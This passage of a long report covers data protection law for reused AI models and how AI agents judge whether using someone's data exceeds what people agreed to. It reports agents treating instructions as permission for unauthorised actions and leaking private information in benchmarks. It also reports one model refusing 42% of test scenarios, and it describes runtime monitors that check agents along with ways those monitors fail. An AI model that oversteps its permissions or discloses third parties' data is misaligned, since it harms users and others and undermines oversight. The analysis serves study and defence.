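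Some models fail by design, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate her voice. For others, the EDPB lists evidence that an authority can examine, though none of it is conclusive:

- whether the developer avoided unsuitable sources and removed irrelevant personal data before training;
- whether it used methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model;
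- whether it tested the model against known attacks, such as membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person was in the training data;
- whether its documents explain who ran the tests, how, and with what results.

Passing a test shows only that the model resists the kind of attack tested. A filter that blocks names in the model's answers reduces the risk from queries, but it does not stop someone who has a copy of the model from examining its parameters. If the authority cannot confirm from the developer's documents that the measures worked, it can find that the developer has failed to demonstrate compliance.

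A model can also stop being anonymous without changing. The EDPB allows authorities to expect different levels of testing for a model that only employees can reach and one open to the public. The retailer's assistant might be anonymous while it runs on the retailer's own computers, but not after other grocers receive copies and can attack them for as long as they like. Better methods of extracting personal data could have the same effect.

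Anonymising a model protects the people in its training data, but not the people it is used to assess. For example, a model may still be able to diagnose strangers even if nobody can recover any patient's record from it.

### Models trained unlawfully

The EDPB also considered what happens when a developer trains a model without a valid legal basis. It did not separately address training that breached purpose limitation, so its answer is only a guide to those cases.

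If the model still contains personal data and the developer goes on using it, the effect of the original breach depends on the circumstances. A developer that relies on legitimate interests has to weigh the breach in the balancing test, partly because people may not expect anyone to use a model trained unlawfully on their data.

Another company that acquires such a model must check how the developer trained it. The company should find out where the data came from, whether the data originated in a breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The check should be more thorough if using the model creates greater risks for the people in the training data. Some AI systems come with a declaration that they comply with EU data protection law, but the EDPB warns that a developer's own declaration is not conclusive proof of compliance.

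If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and unlawful training should not affect its later use. The GDPR still applies to any new personal data that people enter into the model.

This last rule could benefit a company that trains a model illegally and anonymises it afterwards. Authorities can still penalise the training itself. If erasing only the unlawfully used data is impossible, they can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. They can consider the seriousness of the breach, the cost of the measure and whether retraining would remedy the breach. But the EDPB does not explain whether an order to erase an anonymous model would apply to copies the developer has already sold.

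### The proposal to limit the purposes of models

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose a rule for the models themselves. They imagine a university hospital research group that wants to improve psychiatric diagnosis. Patients volunteer voice recordings and their anonymised medical records. The group trains a model to predict depression and anxiety disorders from a person's voice and properly anonymises the model.

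An insurance company then buys the model and runs it on recordings of people who phone to apply for a policy. The GDPR covers this use of the applicants' data, but in practice applicants may have to consent or go without insurance. Alternatively, the hospital could share the anonymised dataset, and the insurer could train its own model. In heise online's interview *AI models*, the two scholars discuss a similar use in recruitment. The article reports that one company already offers software to recognise depressed job applicants by their voices.

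Under their rule, a developer may train, use or pass on a model only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. Anyone who trains a model on an existing dataset, even an anonymous one, must also be able to prove why the data were originally collected and must keep to that purpose. The insurer could therefore use neither the hospital's model nor its recordings to assess applicants.

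Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier sometimes say that a trained model may be used only for the original purpose, and sometimes that it may also be used for compatible ones. If only the original purpose is allowed, the hospital could not let another hospital use the model to study Parkinson's disease. It perhaps could if compatible purposes are allowed too, but someone would have to judge compatibility again.

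The proposal would also require the developer to assess, before training, what else people might do with the model, including things the developer does not intend. If the developer found high-risk uses, it would have to register the model with a central authority, which would list it in a public database.

### Who would approve the purposes

Under the GDPR, the controller chooses the purpose and the data subject may sometimes refuse. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think neither should make the final decision about a model's purpose. They want a democratically legitimate body to decide which purposes are acceptable, using a list drawn up with the groups affected. They cite the European Health Data Space, which lists permitted and forbidden uses, as evidence that this idea is not radical. They leave the hardest part of the proposal, the list itself and the principles for approving later purposes,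 to separate work.

Their main reason for involving such a body is that the harm is collective. The hospital's model exists because a few patients volunteered their recordings, but it can be used to target anyone with a voice. A patient deciding whether to take part is also deciding something for people she will never meet, although she probably doesn't realise it. A right to object would not solve this, because the hospital can train the model without her recording.

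They also want to control the possession of models, not just their use on individuals, because that use can be hard to detect. Suppose an employer's system for choosing whom to interview includes a model that predicts hepatitis B. The system produces only a yes or a no, and never displays or stores the hepatitis prediction. A rejected applicant would find it almost impossible to prove that the prediction had affected the decision.

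Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also argue that such reuse may undermine patients' trust. Patients gave their recordings to improve treatment, and they could reasonably expect nobody to use the resulting model against job applicants or people who need insurance. If they learn that someone has, fewer may volunteer next time.

The two arguments support different rules. The argument from trust supports limiting a model to the purpose for which patients gave their data. The argument from collective harm supports requiring public approval of what models do, whatever their origin. It has little to do with the original purpose, because a job applicant rejected by a model is no better off if the people whose data trained it had agreed to its use in recruitment. The proposal needs both rules, and the second is more ambitious.

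### General-purpose models

The proposal works best for a model like the hospital's, which has one obvious task and a traceable set of patients. A general-purpose language model may be trained on text from millions of people who wrote for many different reasons. Only a purpose so broad that it ruled out almost no use could cover them all.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would limit the purposes of even the most powerful models. The AI Act has a category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under their proposal, developers of models in this category would have to keep to a list of approved purposes, users and settings. This would end general-purpose models as companies now sell them, and would rule out many harmless uses that nobody had thought to list.

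A narrower rule would be easier to defend. It could exempt the general-purpose model and apply when someone adapts it to predict illness, personality or some other sensitive fact about individuals. It would also cover small models, which a threshold based on computing power misses. The hospital's voice model would probably need only a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ operations.

An older objection to limiting the purposes of data analysis comes from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who points out that if data are valuable because they reveal unexpected patterns, nobody can know their uses in advance. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that their rule would allow basic research as a purpose. Researchers could look for any patterns they liked, but putting the resulting model to practical use would require a new review. This is a good answer for a hospital, but repeated reviews would be much more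 burdensome for a company that updates its products every week.

### Published models and enforcement

Some developers publish the numbers that make up a model, known as its weights, so that anyone can download and run it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would allow this, but they would require the developer to state the model's purpose, publish its risk assessment, and wait for the authority's decision if the model allowed high-risk uses. The authority could refuse publication and require hosted access instead, where users send requests to a model on the developer's computers and the developer can reject some of them.

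Hosted access would give the authority someone to hold responsible. Once the weights are public, the stated purpose is little more than a condition in a licence, and anyone can ignore it in private. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier acknowledge that even a faulty published model is hard to recall. Their rule would deter a large insurer with lawyers and a reputation more than a small recruitment firm that copies the weights.

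Ruschemeier argues in the interview with heise online that models are still easier to regulate than datasets because they depend on infrastructure and cannot suddenly appear all over the world. That is true of the largest models, but less so of a voice classifier that runs on a laptop.

Ruschemeier also says in the interview that there is no constitutional basis for regulating anonymous data as such, because one cannot presume that the data will cause harm. The proposed duty to trace the origin of anonymous training data does not contradict this, because it begins only when somebody uses the data to train a model. Proving the original purpose would still be difficult after a dataset has passed through several owners, unless each kept a record.

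Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would rely partly on existing institutions to enforce the rule. The AI Act's EU-wide database of high-risk systems could also record the purposes of models, and the European Commission's AI Office could check that later uses were compatible with them. *Updating purpose limitation for AI*, the Oxford Internet Institute's page for a talk they gave in June 2025, describes the same use of the database, as well as criteria for deciding when to register, monitor or restrict a model's purposes.

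### "Intended purpose" in the AI Act

The AI Act already ties legal duties to an AI system's purpose. The "intended purpose" is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. The intended purpose largely determines whether the system is high-risk. The high-risk uses in Annex III include selecting job applicants and pricing life and health insurance.

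Under Article 25 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The employer who turned the alcohol model into a tool for screening applicants would have to manage the tool's risks, document how it works, arrange human oversight and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. The social media platform would have to cooperate with the employer and supply information, unless it had clearly stated that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

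This rule is useful because it covers the system's new task, even if the model is anonymous, and places the duties on whoever made the change. But it does not require the new task to be compatible with the reason people gave their data. The Act's rules on data quality require the provider of a high-risk system to take account of the original purpose of any personal data in its training set, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that such a duty only adds transparency. An employer could accurately record that the data came from a prevention programme and still use the system for the new task.

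Under the Act, selling a model is not in itself a high-risk activity, and changing a model from one ordinary use to another does not trigger Article 25. The retailer could license its assistant to other grocers without taking on these duties. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier add that a provider might declare a harmless purpose to avoid the high-risk category. They would prefer an authority to judge the purpose from the ways people could use the system.

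The AI Act does not apply to a model developed and put into service only for scientific research. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which keeps this exemption. The exemption would cover the hospital while it did research, but not the insurer.

Most of the duties do not apply yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include recruitment and insurance.

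### Deletion orders in the United States

The FTC has used a harsher remedy, ordering companies to destroy models they built with misused data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data for political profiling, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from them. In 2021 it applied the same remedy to Everalbum's facial recognition models.

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photographs. According to the FTC, the company used faces from users' photographs to develop facial recognition technology that it sold to businesses. The FTC also said that Everalbum had told users it would not apply facial recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on, but the feature was on by default for most of them. The company had also promised to delete the pictures of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. Its settlement with the FTC required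 it to delete those pictures and the models it had developed with users' photographs and videos.

Similar orders followed. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023, the camera company Ring had to delete models derived from customers' videos it had reviewed unlawfully, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete algorithms developed from images of its shoppers.

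The American remedy of deleting the model takes away what the company gained, which a fine may not do. Deletion can be ordered even if no one can recover a person's photograph from the model, so anonymising the model is no defence. In this respect it goes further than the GDPR does once an anonymous model is in use.

But the FTC has to show that the company deceived people, treated them unfairly, or broke a specific law such as the one protecting children's data online. If the hospital had told patients plainly that it might sell the voice model to insurers, an order like Everalbum's would be much harder to justify, and insurers would still assess applicants with the same model. Deletion also comes after the model has been reused, and an order binds only the company that receives it, while copies may already be running elsewhere. An authority would probably hesitate to destroy a large model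 that many people rely on because of one unlawful batch of data, and the EDPB's emphasis on proportionality also weighs against doing so.

### Moving a model to a new task

None of these rules requires a developer to consider both the people in the training data and the people the model will judge. A developer can do this itself:

1. Find out whose data went into the model, why they gave them and what the collector promised. If the model came from a supplier, ask for this information and for any finding by an authority or court that the training was unlawful.
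2. Test whether someone could recover personal data from the model in its new setting, taking account of who will have access to it.
3. If the model is not clearly anonymous, carry out the compatibility test for the people in the training data. If it is anonymous, ask anyway whether they would have expected this use and whether they would have objected.
4. Identify the people the model will now judge and the data it will need about them. These data have an original purpose of their own, so the new use has to be compatible with that purpose and have a legal basis.
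5. Test the model's accuracy on people like them, because results from the old task may not carry over.
6. Establish what happens to someone when the model is wrong, whether she will know that it played a part, and whether she can refuse without losing the job or the policy.
7. Check the current text of the AI Act, including Article 25, to see whether the new task is forbidden or high-risk.
8. Before passing the model on, write the permitted tasks into the contract and give the recipient the record of these answers.

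Developers can easily underestimate the fifth step. Suppose the hospital's voice model correctly identifies 90% of people with depression and 90% of people without it. In a clinic where half of 1,000 patients are depressed, it flags 500 people, of whom 450 are depressed. Among 1,000 job applicants, of whom 50 are depressed, it flags 45 who are depressed and 95 who are not. More than two-thirds of the flagged applicants are therefore not depressed, even though the model is as accurate as before.

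The retailer might face a less dramatic version of the same decision if its repaired assistant turns out to be good at recognising customers who are about to ask for more time to pay, and a manager wants to use it to decide which new customers must pay in advance. The old customers explained their money troubles to get help, and few would have wanted the shop to use their messages to refuse credit to others. The new customers have written to ask about deliveries, and using their messages to assess their finances is hardly compatible with that purpose. Using the assistant this way may also count as assessing creditworthiness, which is another high-risk use under the AI Act. The retailer should drop the idea even if the assistant is anonymous.

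Using the assistant to answer questions about the retailer's new dairy range would be much easier to justify. The assistant would still be helping people with their orders, and a wrong answer about the price of butter is easy to correct.

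## How an AI system could judge whether a use exceeds what people agreed to

An AI agent is a system that takes actions for someone, such as reading files or sending messages. The question of reuse arises on a small scale when a person gives an agent access to her mailbox so that it can book a flight. The mailbox holds years of messages that she and others wrote for other reasons, and each time the agent opens one, it has to decide whether using it is part of the task. The vegetable-box retailer might assess a new use of its data a few times a year, but an agent might make 50 such decisions in a day. If it got 99% of them right, it would still make a mistake every two days on average.

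AI agents sometimes interpret their permissions too broadly. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission for actions nobody had authorised. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report published the same month on unintended actions that its model Claude had taken during evaluations and internal use.

### Contextual integrity

Most research on this kind of judgement starts from contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. If a patient tells her doctor that she is depressed, the doctor can tell a specialist without breaking the norms of medicine. Telling her employer would break them, even though the information is the same and she shared it willingly.

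Adam Barth and colleagues formalised the theory in 2006. They described each flow by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition on which it passes, such as "in confidence". A change in any of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) uses a simpler test, which requires that the setting call for the information and that the recipient have a legitimate role in that setting. The difficult case is a recipient who has such a role in a different setting, like a nurse who may read a patient's file on the ward but asks about the patient at a party.

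Contextual integrity overlaps with purpose limitation, but it starts with who learns what from whom rather than what the controller is trying to achieve. The retailer's pricing plan gives no new person access to the chats, so someone who checked only the recipients would miss the problem. Nissenbaum's theory can still account for it, because customers described their troubles on the condition that this was to get help, but purpose limitation addresses it directly.

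Contextual integrity has the advantage when no company has stated a purpose. When a friend confides in someone by email, there is no privacy notice, and the GDPR does not apply to what the recipient does with that email in her purely personal life, though it can apply to the company that runs her AI agent. The norms also come from the setting, so nobody can widen them by rewriting a document. But they can change, because Nissenbaum accepts a practice that breaks an established norm if it serves the values of the setting better. This makes them more open to dispute than a purpose fixed when the data was collected.

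An agent needs both ideas, because it can misuse a message by passing it on and also by acting on it privately.

### Steps an agent could follow

The legal reasoning can be turned into a short procedure:

1. **Identify what the access was for.** The evidence is the instruction, the reason behind it and what someone handing over a mailbox would normally assume. Technical access is weak evidence, since few mail systems let a user share only her flight confirmations. The agent should settle this before it finds anything tempting.
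2. **Describe the proposed action as each affected person would.** They include the user, whoever wrote the message, anyone it mentions and whoever would receive it.
3. **Weigh the action.** The agent considers its link to the task, the setting the information came from, how sensitive it is, the consequences, and whether anyone could undo them. The first four come from the compatibility test. Reversibility matters more here than in the legal test because an agent has little time to put safeguards in place.
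4. **Look for a way to do the task with less information.**
5. **Act, ask or decline.** The agent acts if the task plainly needs the step and nobody would be surprised by what others learn. It asks if the user could authorise the step but hasn't. It declines if she has no right to authorise it.
6. **Record what it used and whom it told**, in a form that the user can check.

An agent can also ask too many questions. A user who gets 30 questions about one flight will start approving them unread, and her approval is then weak evidence that she agrees. The agent should save its questions for steps that are both doubtful and hard to undo.

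### A medical letter and a cheaper flight

Suppose Elena asks an AI agent with access to her mailbox to move her Lisbon flight to the following week as cheaply as it can. The airline charges €140 for the change but waives the fee for passengers who send medical evidence. While looking for the booking number, the agent opens a hospital letter and learns that Elena is having a knee operation on the day of the original flight. It could send the letter to the airline and save her the fee.

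She gave the agent access so that it could find and change the booking. "As cheaply as it can" specifies which flight to prefer. The agent could also describe the task as "saving Elena money", which would cover sending the letter, but that description is too broad because it would equally cover searching her mail for a bereavement that qualifies for a discount. "Making the business work better" was too broad for the retailer for the same reason.

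The agent might describe the step as attaching a supporting document, but Elena would say that her assistant told an airline about her operation. The hospital wrote to tell her when to arrive, and the airline's staff would learn her surgeon's name as well as the date.

The link to the task is fairly close, because the operation may well be why she is moving the flight. The other considerations favour caution. The letter comes from a confidential relationship and concerns her health, and once the airline has it, she cannot make its staff forget it, whereas she might get the €140 back later. The agent should therefore ask her, even though she would probably agree.

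The question should give her a real choice. The agent can tell her that the letter names her operation, that a short doctor's note might be enough, and that she can pay instead. It should ask her privately, because a notification on a screen she is sharing with colleagues would reveal the operation before she had decided. Whatever she answers, the agent has no reason to remember the operation for later tasks.

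Small changes to the facts change the answer:

| Possible step | What matters | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Send the letter after Elena has told the agent to use it for the fee | She chose the information and the recipient | Act, leaving out pages the airline doesn't need |
| Pick an aisle seat because of her knee | Nobody else learns about the operation, and she can change the seat | Act, and tell her why |
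| Request a wheelchair at the airport | The request itself reveals a health problem | Ask |
| Send an email in which her travelling companion, Tom, describes his cancer treatment | Tom wrote to a friend, and Elena cannot consent for him | Decline, and suggest that she ask Tom |
| Use last year's letter to claim that she is unfit to fly now | The airline would be deceived | Decline, even if Elena insists |

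The aisle seat is the least comfortable of these answers. No information leaves the mailbox, so the choice raises little concern under contextual integrity, but some people would find it uncanny that a booking tool had acted on a hospital letter. A one-sentence explanation of the choice would let her object.

### The first tests of language models

ConfAIde, which Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues presented in 2024, was an early test of whether language models respect such norms. At the lowest of its four levels, a model rated how sensitive a type of information was. At the highest, it summarised a meeting for a group that included someone who was not supposed to learn a secret. GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of the situations where people would have withheld it, and ChatGPT did so in 57%.

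PrivacyLens, by Yijia Shao and colleagues (2024), tested separately whether models could identify a privacy norm and whether they followed it. The researchers asked models whether a disclosure was acceptable, and also gave them a user's instruction and checked the message they wrote. Models did better at answering the questions than at following the norms in their messages. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%, even when told to protect privacy.

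These models are now outdated, but the difference between answering and acting still matters, because an agent that can explain why Elena's letter is confidential may attach it anyway.

### Tests of agents

Newer tests give agents a whole set of applications to work in. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios they had built around invented messages, calendars, shopping lists and to-do lists. Each scenario contained some items that the agent had to pass on and others that it had to keep back. On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of scenarios.

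A model's ability to do the task was a poor predictor of whether it would leak information. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything it should have in 81% of scenarios and leaked in 14%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 97% and leaked in 98%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 19% of scenarios, partly because it refused 42% of them. It leaked in about a third of the scenarios it attempted.

In a smaller trial, agents had to use the applications through their on-screen interfaces. A user asked the agent to send a colleague, Nora, a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list. Claude Opus 4.7 took the instruction literally and sent her all 12, including those about the vet, the plumber and the dry-cleaner. A human assistant would have understood that a status update for a colleague is about work.

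*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Booking. Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code software leaked protected information least often, in 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's software leaked it most often, in 94.4%. Claude Opus 5 leaked it in 43.6% of tasks when run in OpenClaw, so the software around a model also affects how often it leaks information.

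Agents protected information that looks sensitive much better than information that is sensitive because of where it came from. They leaked 17.1% of credit card details, on average, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Going by these figures, Elena's hospital letter would be safer than a booking at a hotel next to a fertility clinic, even though the booking could reveal just as much.

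Guo and colleagues also ran each task five times, and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46.0% of tasks. If every task had carried the same independent 32.5% risk of a leak on each run, the figure would have been about 86%. The leaks must therefore cluster in particular tasks, which suggests that the model misjudges certain situations fairly consistently. An agent that checked its decision by running it again would catch only some of these errors.

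Neither set of percentages estimates what happens in ordinary use, because Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that tempt agents to overshare, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked information.

### Memory, training and company

An agent with a long memory has more opportunities to get this wrong. CIMemories, another test by Mireshghallah and colleagues, gives a model over 100 facts about an invented person and a series of tasks that each need only some of those facts. Over 40 tasks, the share of facts that GPT-5 had disclosed inappropriately rose from 0.1% to 9.6%. Even a very low rate per task can add up for someone who uses the same assistant every day.

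Guangchen Lan and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about contextual integrity using only about 700 invented examples, and the models then leaked less information on PrivacyLens too. But Goel and other colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning for other purposes can make a model worse at following contextual privacy norms, even when the fine-tuning looks harmless. A developer would therefore have to repeat the tests after each update.

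*Privacy Conductor* (2026) reports that neither larger models nor deeper reasoning solved the problem in tests of workplace agents. Other agents' behavior can also affect an agent's judgment. In *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents that saw others disclose things became more likely to treat sensitive details as shareable. A similar problem exists in the law of reasonable expectations, where a bad practice can come to count as justified because it is common.

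The easiest remedy so far is a better instruction. Goel and Gurevych told three models to name the recipient, and the norms appropriate to that recipient, before writing anything. Leaks in attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the models also completed more tasks properly. A four-point checklist worked about as well. This is the best evidence that the second step of the procedure, describing the action from other people's point of view, is worth doing, though it comes from only three models.

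### Testing legal judgement

These tests measure disclosure, which is only part of what a compatibility assessment covers. They are also designed to exclude the hardest cases. Guo and colleagues had a language model judge each item as three people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, and protected an item only if all three objected. They also made sure that an agent could finish every task without the protected information. Elena's case differs on both counts because relaxed people might well send the letter, and sending it would save her money.

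Other tests draw more directly on the law. PrivaCI-Bench uses real court decisions to test whether models can judge if a flow of information was lawful. *ContextLens* (2026) has models assess cases against the GDPR's general principles and the AI Act. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents break EU law while carrying out innocent requests, and its legal materials include the GDPR's ban on incompatible processing in Article 5(1)(b). *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes a system that compares texts with Canadian and Quebec rules.

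None of the four is designed mainly to test the judgement in Article 6(4), which would require a model to compare two purposes and weigh conflicting factors. Kostadinova's thesis, described earlier, attempted this, but not with language models.

A good test could give a model pairs of similar cases with different answers, like the vehicle registry and the school that both passed on contact details. It could also present each case twice, once in the developer's words and once in the data subject's. If a model approved "optimise prices using support data" but rejected "charge ill customers more" as a description of the same use, that would show that its answer depended on the wording. The cases would have to be new, because the Working Party's examples have been online since 2013 and models have probably been trained on them.

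### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, describes how its models should handle permissions. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new version says models should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, check with the user about any step she might not endorse on reflection, and not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An agent that sent Elena's letter because it was sure she would want the €140 would be doing this.

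The revision adds a part on conversations, memories and other context. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes one of its examples, in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT knows from another conversation that she is pregnant and should leave that out. That answer is right but easy to reach, since the message works just as well if it doesn't mention the pregnancy. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples for having answers so clear that they give little help with hard cases.

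Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement and less on ranked rules. It compares Claude to a conscientious professional who stays within what she was asked and authorised to do, uses her access responsibly, and does not harm or deceive third parties for a client. It also warns Claude against motivated reasoning when a task is hard to finish, and asks it to be especially careful before concluding that a boundary does not apply.

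The two companies differ more on how a model should reach the answer than on what it should do with Elena's letter. Both would have it stay within the task and ask when in doubt. OpenAI's document ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and Tom is none of these. He is covered instead by the duty to limit harm and by what Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as care for the circumstances of those affected. Under Anthropic's document, Claude should similarly consider people who are not giving it instructions, without giving them a say in what it does. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI now lets users override the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects. That is reasonable when the side effects fall on the user, but less so when they fall on Tom.

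Both documents describe aims. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic admits something similar about Claude.

### What regulators have said about agents

So far, regulators have addressed the companies behind agents more than the agents' own decisions. In a January 2026 report on agents, the ICO listed new risks to data protection, including setting purposes too broadly in order to allow for open-ended tasks. The Irish regulator's December statement, described earlier, was about companies that wanted to train models on messages their agents could read.

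A general-purpose agent has no obvious narrow purpose, so it is tempting to state a broad one. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that it is difficult to specify in advance which personal data an agent will process, or for what purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds the same difficulty under the AI Act. A provider that cannot predict how customers will use its agent must either exclude uses such as recruitment and credit, in both its contracts and its software, or build the agent to the strictest standard it can foresee.

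The purpose could instead be defined separately for each task. Elena wrote "Change the Lisbon flight" herself, and it is far more specific than anything in a provider's terms. Her request would meet the legal requirement for a specified purpose fairly well, as long as the provider did not also treat it as permission to keep the hospital letter for product development.

### What carries over from the law

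The most useful lesson an agent can take from data protection law is to read a permission for its substance. The Working Party expected companies to read their own notices this way. An agent that can open every message in a mailbox should not infer that it may use every message. The to-do list that went to Nora shows what happens when an agent follows only the words of a permission.

The affected person's viewpoint also carries over, and it fills a gap in the developers' documents. A ranking of instructions settles whether the agent should obey Elena or the company that supplied it, but the agent can't learn from that ranking what Tom had in mind when he wrote about his treatment. Each email in effect has two original purposes, the sender's reason for sending it and the mailbox owner's reason for giving the agent access, and an action should be compatible with both.

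The retailer has to justify its assessment to a regulator that can fine it, and a manager's name is on the record. An AI agent can't be held accountable in this way because it has nothing to lose. The reasons it writes down also may not be what caused it to act, so its log is useful evidence of what it read and sent but a much weaker justification for what it did. Responsibility has to stay with the people and companies that deploy the agent, and sometimes with the user.

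The retailer can spend a month reviewing its repair plan, consult its data protection officer and ask some customers. An agent has only seconds, and the fare may disappear while it waits for Elena to look at her phone. Waiting can still be the better choice, because losing the fare costs a known amount and a disclosure may do far more harm.

The data subject is also harder to identify. In the retailer's case, the customers' interests are on one side and the shop's on the other, but Elena both instructs the agent and is one of the people the data concern. If her employer supplies the agent, the employer may want the cheapest fare and a copy of the paperwork, while Elena wants her operation kept from her manager and Tom wants nobody told anything. The legal test compares a controller's plan with what data subjects would expect, and has no method for deciding whose wishes take priority when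 several people disagree. A workable rule for an agent is that each person can authorise the disclosure only of facts about themselves. This doesn't work for shared facts, such as a hereditary disease, but it would settle most disputes over a mailbox.

### Flexible judgement and fixed limits

A developer can get the answer it wants from a flexible test by choosing how to describe its plan, and an agent trained to complete tasks has a similar bias toward finding that a use is allowed. It could call the hospital letter a supporting document, emphasize the €140 and predict that Elena would agree. An agent that reasons better will make this case more convincingly, so a well-written justification is not a reason to trust its conclusion.

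Fixed limits remove the need for a model to judge each use. *Privacy Conductor* argues for enforcing them in the software around the model, because models' judgements about privacy norms change with small variations in the prompt, and training a model to reason about those norms still leaves the decision to the model. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) turns four GDPR principles, including purpose limitation, into formal rules. A monitor labels each of the agent's actions with the kind of data and the purpose, and raises an alarm as soon as an action breaks a rule.

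Ordinary mailbox permissions offer much less. As van Binsbergen and colleagues explain, conventional access control checks a request once, before anyone opens the data, and does not control what happens next. Usage control keeps checking while somebody uses the data and can withdraw permission partway through. Usage control suits an agent better because Elena does not mind the agent reading her mail for a booking number and would object only to some of what it might do afterwards.

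Fixed limits can fail too. A monitor depends on its labels, so if the software labels the hospital letter "travel documents", the rule will let it through. Rules that ignore the task can also block too much. Goel and Gurevych tried a separate filter that removed doubtful items from messages before the agent sent them. Leaks fell from 37.7% of tasks to 10.2%, but the share of tasks completed properly fell from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the filter did not take into account what the task needed. The instructions that made the agent consider its recipient reduced leaks almost as much and improved the agent's work.

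Fixed limits make sense where a mistake would be serious and permanent, and the agent can use judgement elsewhere. It would never send health information out of the mailbox without the user's explicit agreement, and would need more than her agreement to send anything sensitive about a third party. It could not give itself new access or relax these limits, however good its reasons. Within them, it could do small things nobody had specified, like choosing the aisle seat, as long as they were easy to undo and revealed nothing new to anyone. In every other doubtful case, it could ask, or do less than the instruction literally allowed, but it could not do more.

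Under this arrangement, if the software recognised the letter as health information, it would hold the letter until Elena answered, however the agent described it. The software would probably let the wheelchair request through, because the request contains no medical document and few programmers would think to list it. The agent would stop to ask Elena only if it considered what the airline would learn from the request.
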